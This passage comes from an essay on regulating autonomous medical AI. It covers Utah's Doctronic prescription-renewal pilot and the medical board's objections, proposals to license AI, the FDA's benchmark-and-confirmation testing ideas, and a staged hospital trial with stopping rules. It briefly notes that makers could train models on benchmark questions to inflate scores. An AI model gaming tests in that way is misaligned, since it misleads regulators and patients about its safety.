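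When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases. This figure is biased in the AI's favour because the second physician, like the tumour board at Manipal, reconsidered only the disagreements.

These rates are weak evidence about harm because the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. Suppose the man with atrial fibrillation had been taking apixaban when his ulcer bled. The pharmacy database would show a valid prescription, and he might not mention the ulcer because he thinks of apixaban as a heart drug. The AI would recommend renewal, the physician would agree, and the case would count as a success. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered part of this problem in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which examines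 whether renewals should require access to the patient's existing health record.

Agreement rates also count every disagreement equally, although a single renewal of the wrong drug could kill someone and sixteen requests for a recent blood test could be harmless. An unnecessary escalation can also do harm if the patient runs out of tablets while he waits. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has started an independent review. The results have no comparison group, so they don't show whether ordinary doctors, who often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, would have done better or worse.

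The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* gives some safety information from about three months into the pilot. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident, and Doctronic had graded its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the state judged that the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. This is mildly reassuring, but physicians had approved every renewal up to then, and a patient who has a bleed two months after a renewal may never connect it with the website. The state also said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

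### The dispute over the pilot

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. TechTarget reports that the board argued that renewing a prescription requires a new clinical decision about the dose, side effects and interactions. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal, where someone has to judge whether the drug caused it.

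The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused to suspend the pilot because a licensed physician was reviewing every decision in phase one. That review addresses the concern about patients at the time but does not justify phase two, when patients may receive the drug before any physician sees their case. The department also said that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the law did not require it to consult the board, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*. The state has since formed a working group with the board.

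The board's members have a professional interest in reserving prescribing for doctors, and their letter came before the first results. But they also handle complaints about prescribing, so leaving them out seems unwise. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the pilot is a doctor.

Michelle Mello of Stanford University criticised the contract in *JAMA Health Forum*. According to TechTarget, one of her objections is that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. The contract makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system, and Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance. But preserving patients' right to sue does not establish what they would have to prove against an AI, so her objection largely stands.

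Her other objection is "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny the original received. The contract offers some protection by barring Doctronic from renewing drugs that aren't on the list. But the director of the state's AI office can approve changes to the proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division, and the medical board has no vote. Doctronic already hopes to add injectables, such as some diabetes drugs, once it has shown the system is safe.

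In August the pilot was still in phase one, so either few patients had used it or the state had deliberately kept it there. By October Utah had pilots with three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Doctronic's original twelve months ended on 24 October 2026, and the state could extend the pilot once, by up to a year. As of November there seems to be no public record of whether it did.

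### Licensing AI

Utah's waiver is temporary, so a permanent programme would need a different legal basis. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has proposed in *Health Affairs* requiring AI to have something like a medical licence, with common standards for when a system is ready to practise. He told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect already given a medical licence to "something that is not human". He wants standards as rigorous as those for doctors, but doesn't oppose AI prescribing.

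A licence would have clear advantages over separate deals with companies. Every maker would have to pass the same test, the public could see the standard, and a licensing body could investigate complaints and withdraw licences. Withdrawal would matter more for a model than for a doctor, because a doctor who misunderstands a drug interaction affects her own patients, while a model with the same fault could repeat the mistake in every hospital that uses it.

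A doctor's licence is too broad to copy directly for AI. The law lets a dermatologist prescribe heart drugs and relies on her training and judgement to stop her from going beyond what she knows. Models often answer when they have too little information, so an AI licence should cover named tasks and a particular version of the system, much as a drug's approval covers certain diseases.

Some legislators want to go further than a waiver. ABC News reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let an AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the product. Requiring both permissions would close a regulatory gap seen in Utah, where a patient could use a system that neither the state nor the federal government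 has fully checked. Aaron argues that this system, made by Doctronic, is a medical device under federal law, but the company regards it as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

### The FDA's competence test

In its August discussion paper, the FDA considers borrowing from medical training. Examiners test a doctor's knowledge and reasoning without covering every case she might meet, and then she practises under supervision. As Lenz describes, the agency is considering a similar two-part test for devices that use generative AI.

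The first part, benchmarking, takes place away from patients. Standard, reusable sets of cases would test a device's clinical knowledge, analysis, safety, and ability to handle unfamiliar cases. This would make products easier to compare, but makers could train their models on the test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the sets would need secret questions that change regularly.

The second part, clinical confirmation, would test how the device performs with real users, patients and routines. The options include running it on old patient records, using actors as patients, having clinicians judge its outputs, prospective studies, and shadow deployment, in which the device works on live cases without affecting care. These methods could reveal problems that don't show up in examination scores. But some provide much stronger evidence than others, and a maker given the choice would usually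 pick old records over a prospective study. For a device that prescribes without review, the minimum should be a prospective study that measures patient outcomes.

The FDA is also unsure what a device's performance should be compared with. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that one idea is to use the average clinician. That seems too lenient if a specialist is available, and perhaps too strict if the patient would otherwise wait until morning. Lenz adds that the paper does not explain how makers should set the requirements that pass marks would be based on, which she thinks should have come first.

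The FDA suggests monitoring a device after it goes on sale by repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of its output, and watching for declining performance. In return, the agency might accept more uncertainty before approval. This is a reasonable exchange for frequent tasks whose harms appear quickly, such as adjusting insulin. It is much riskier for a drug that damages the liver over two years, because many patients could take it before monitoring detected the harm. Random samples also miss rare errors, so reviewers should check more of the outputs that involve dangerous drugs or unusual cases.

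Lenz says the FDA has in practice been reluctant to accept such exchanges. She also thinks the ideas for testing before approval fit existing procedures. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* disagrees and says the approach as a whole would almost certainly need a change in the statute.

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The American Medical Association has called for oversight in proportion to risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants rules that are workable for the hospitals and clinics using the devices. The Chamber also prefers testing specific tasks, which may suit its members but also fits the evidence that a model's skill at one task poorly predicts its skill at another.

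Monitoring takes staff, and in a December 2025 letter to the FDA, the AHA asked that it not be too burdensome. The AHA warned that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the people and technology to manage complex AI, according to 24x7, a trade magazine about medical equipment. These hospitals often have the fewest doctors, so an autonomous system could help them most. The systems' makers or regional groups of hospitals would have to do much of the monitoring for them.

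### Which hospital tasks come first

Some of the first hospital products to use generative AI in this way write drafts. In 2026 the FDA gave its Breakthrough designation to two programs that draft chest X-ray reports, Cognita Chest X-Ray in March and Aidoc's First Read by June. The designation speeds up development and review but does not permit the product's sale, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. A radiologist reviews each draft, and if the report has no effect until she signs it, the program still only advises. However, a finished draft makes it tempting to sign without looking closely at the X-ray.

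An older example of autonomous diagnosis is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018. The program examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and decides whether to refer the patient. In an earlier trial in primary care clinics, it had to detect more than 85 percent of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5 percent of those without it. It detected about 87 percent and cleared about 91 percent. IDx-DR doesn't answer questions, but its task was narrow and it had to reach pass marks set in advance, which Utah's contract lacks.

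Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told the Associated Press that AI could also take over ordering tests and analysing results, so that doctors could manage thousands more patients. Bruce said that two Utah health systems that run hospitals, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the state's wider experiment.

A good first task for a hospital AI to do on its own would be common, easy to reverse, and quick to show whether it had worked. Replacing potassium is one possibility. Many patients on water tablets lose potassium, and too little or too much can disturb the heart's rhythm. A blood test the next morning shows whether the dose was right. Many hospitals already let nurses replace potassium under a written protocol, so a hospital should first ask whether a language model adds anything. It might, for example by finding in the notes that the patient has just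 started a drug that raises potassium. Giving a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke would be a poor first task, because the drug can cause a bleed in the brain that nobody can undo.

### How a hospital could run a staged trial

The hospital could begin with silent running, which the FDA calls shadow deployment. For a few months the system would write potassium orders that no clinician saw, while doctors and nurses treated patients as usual. Independent reviewers would then look for dangerous orders, such as a large dose for someone with failing kidneys. They would need access to the whole record, including anything the system had missed.

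Silent running can't show whether patients would do better with the system, because clinicians still decide their treatment. It also can't show whether staff would stop checking the system's decisions. In the next stage, the system would therefore give advice that a clinician must approve. After that, its orders would take effect after an hour unless a pharmacist canceled them. Only then would some orders take effect without review. At each stage, the hospital could randomly assign wards to the system or to usual care. Without this comparison, it could mistake a change in its patients for an effect of the system.

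The main measures should be patient outcomes. For potassium, these would be the share of patients with a normal level the next day, dangerously high levels, heart rhythm disturbances, and deaths. Staff time and delays matter too, since reducing them is part of the reason to use the system. Agreement with clinicians is worth recording during silent running, when there is little else to measure, but it should not decide whether the system gets more authority.

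The hospital should also decide in advance when to stop. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that Utah could change or cancel its pilot on the basis of monthly reports, but the contract does not specify what result would lead to this. Suppose that usual care produces a dangerously high potassium level after 4 in 1,000 doses. A hospital might pause the system if this happened 6 or more times in its first 500 doses, when 2 would be expected. The table shows how often this rule would pause the system:

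| True rate of dangerously high levels | Expected cases in 500 doses | Chance of a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Same as usual care | 2 | About 2% |
| Twice as high | 4 | About 21% |
| Four times as high | 8 | About 81% |

The rule would rarely pause a safe system and would usually catch a very dangerous one, but it would probably miss a doubling of the risk. A lower limit would catch more unsafe systems but also pause more safe ones. To detect a doubling reliably, the hospital would need records of thousands of doses, which it could perhaps get by sharing data with other hospitals. If the system plausibly caused even one death, the hospital should pause it, whatever the count.

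Finally, one named person should be responsible for the system's role, with the time to read the reports and the authority to switch it off without asking the vendor or a committee. The contract should require the vendor to tell this person before the model changes, so that they can first test the new version on recent cases without clinicians seeing its answers. They should also keep a list of permitted tasks, with an expiry date for each. If nobody renews a permission, the system goes back to only giving advice on that task.
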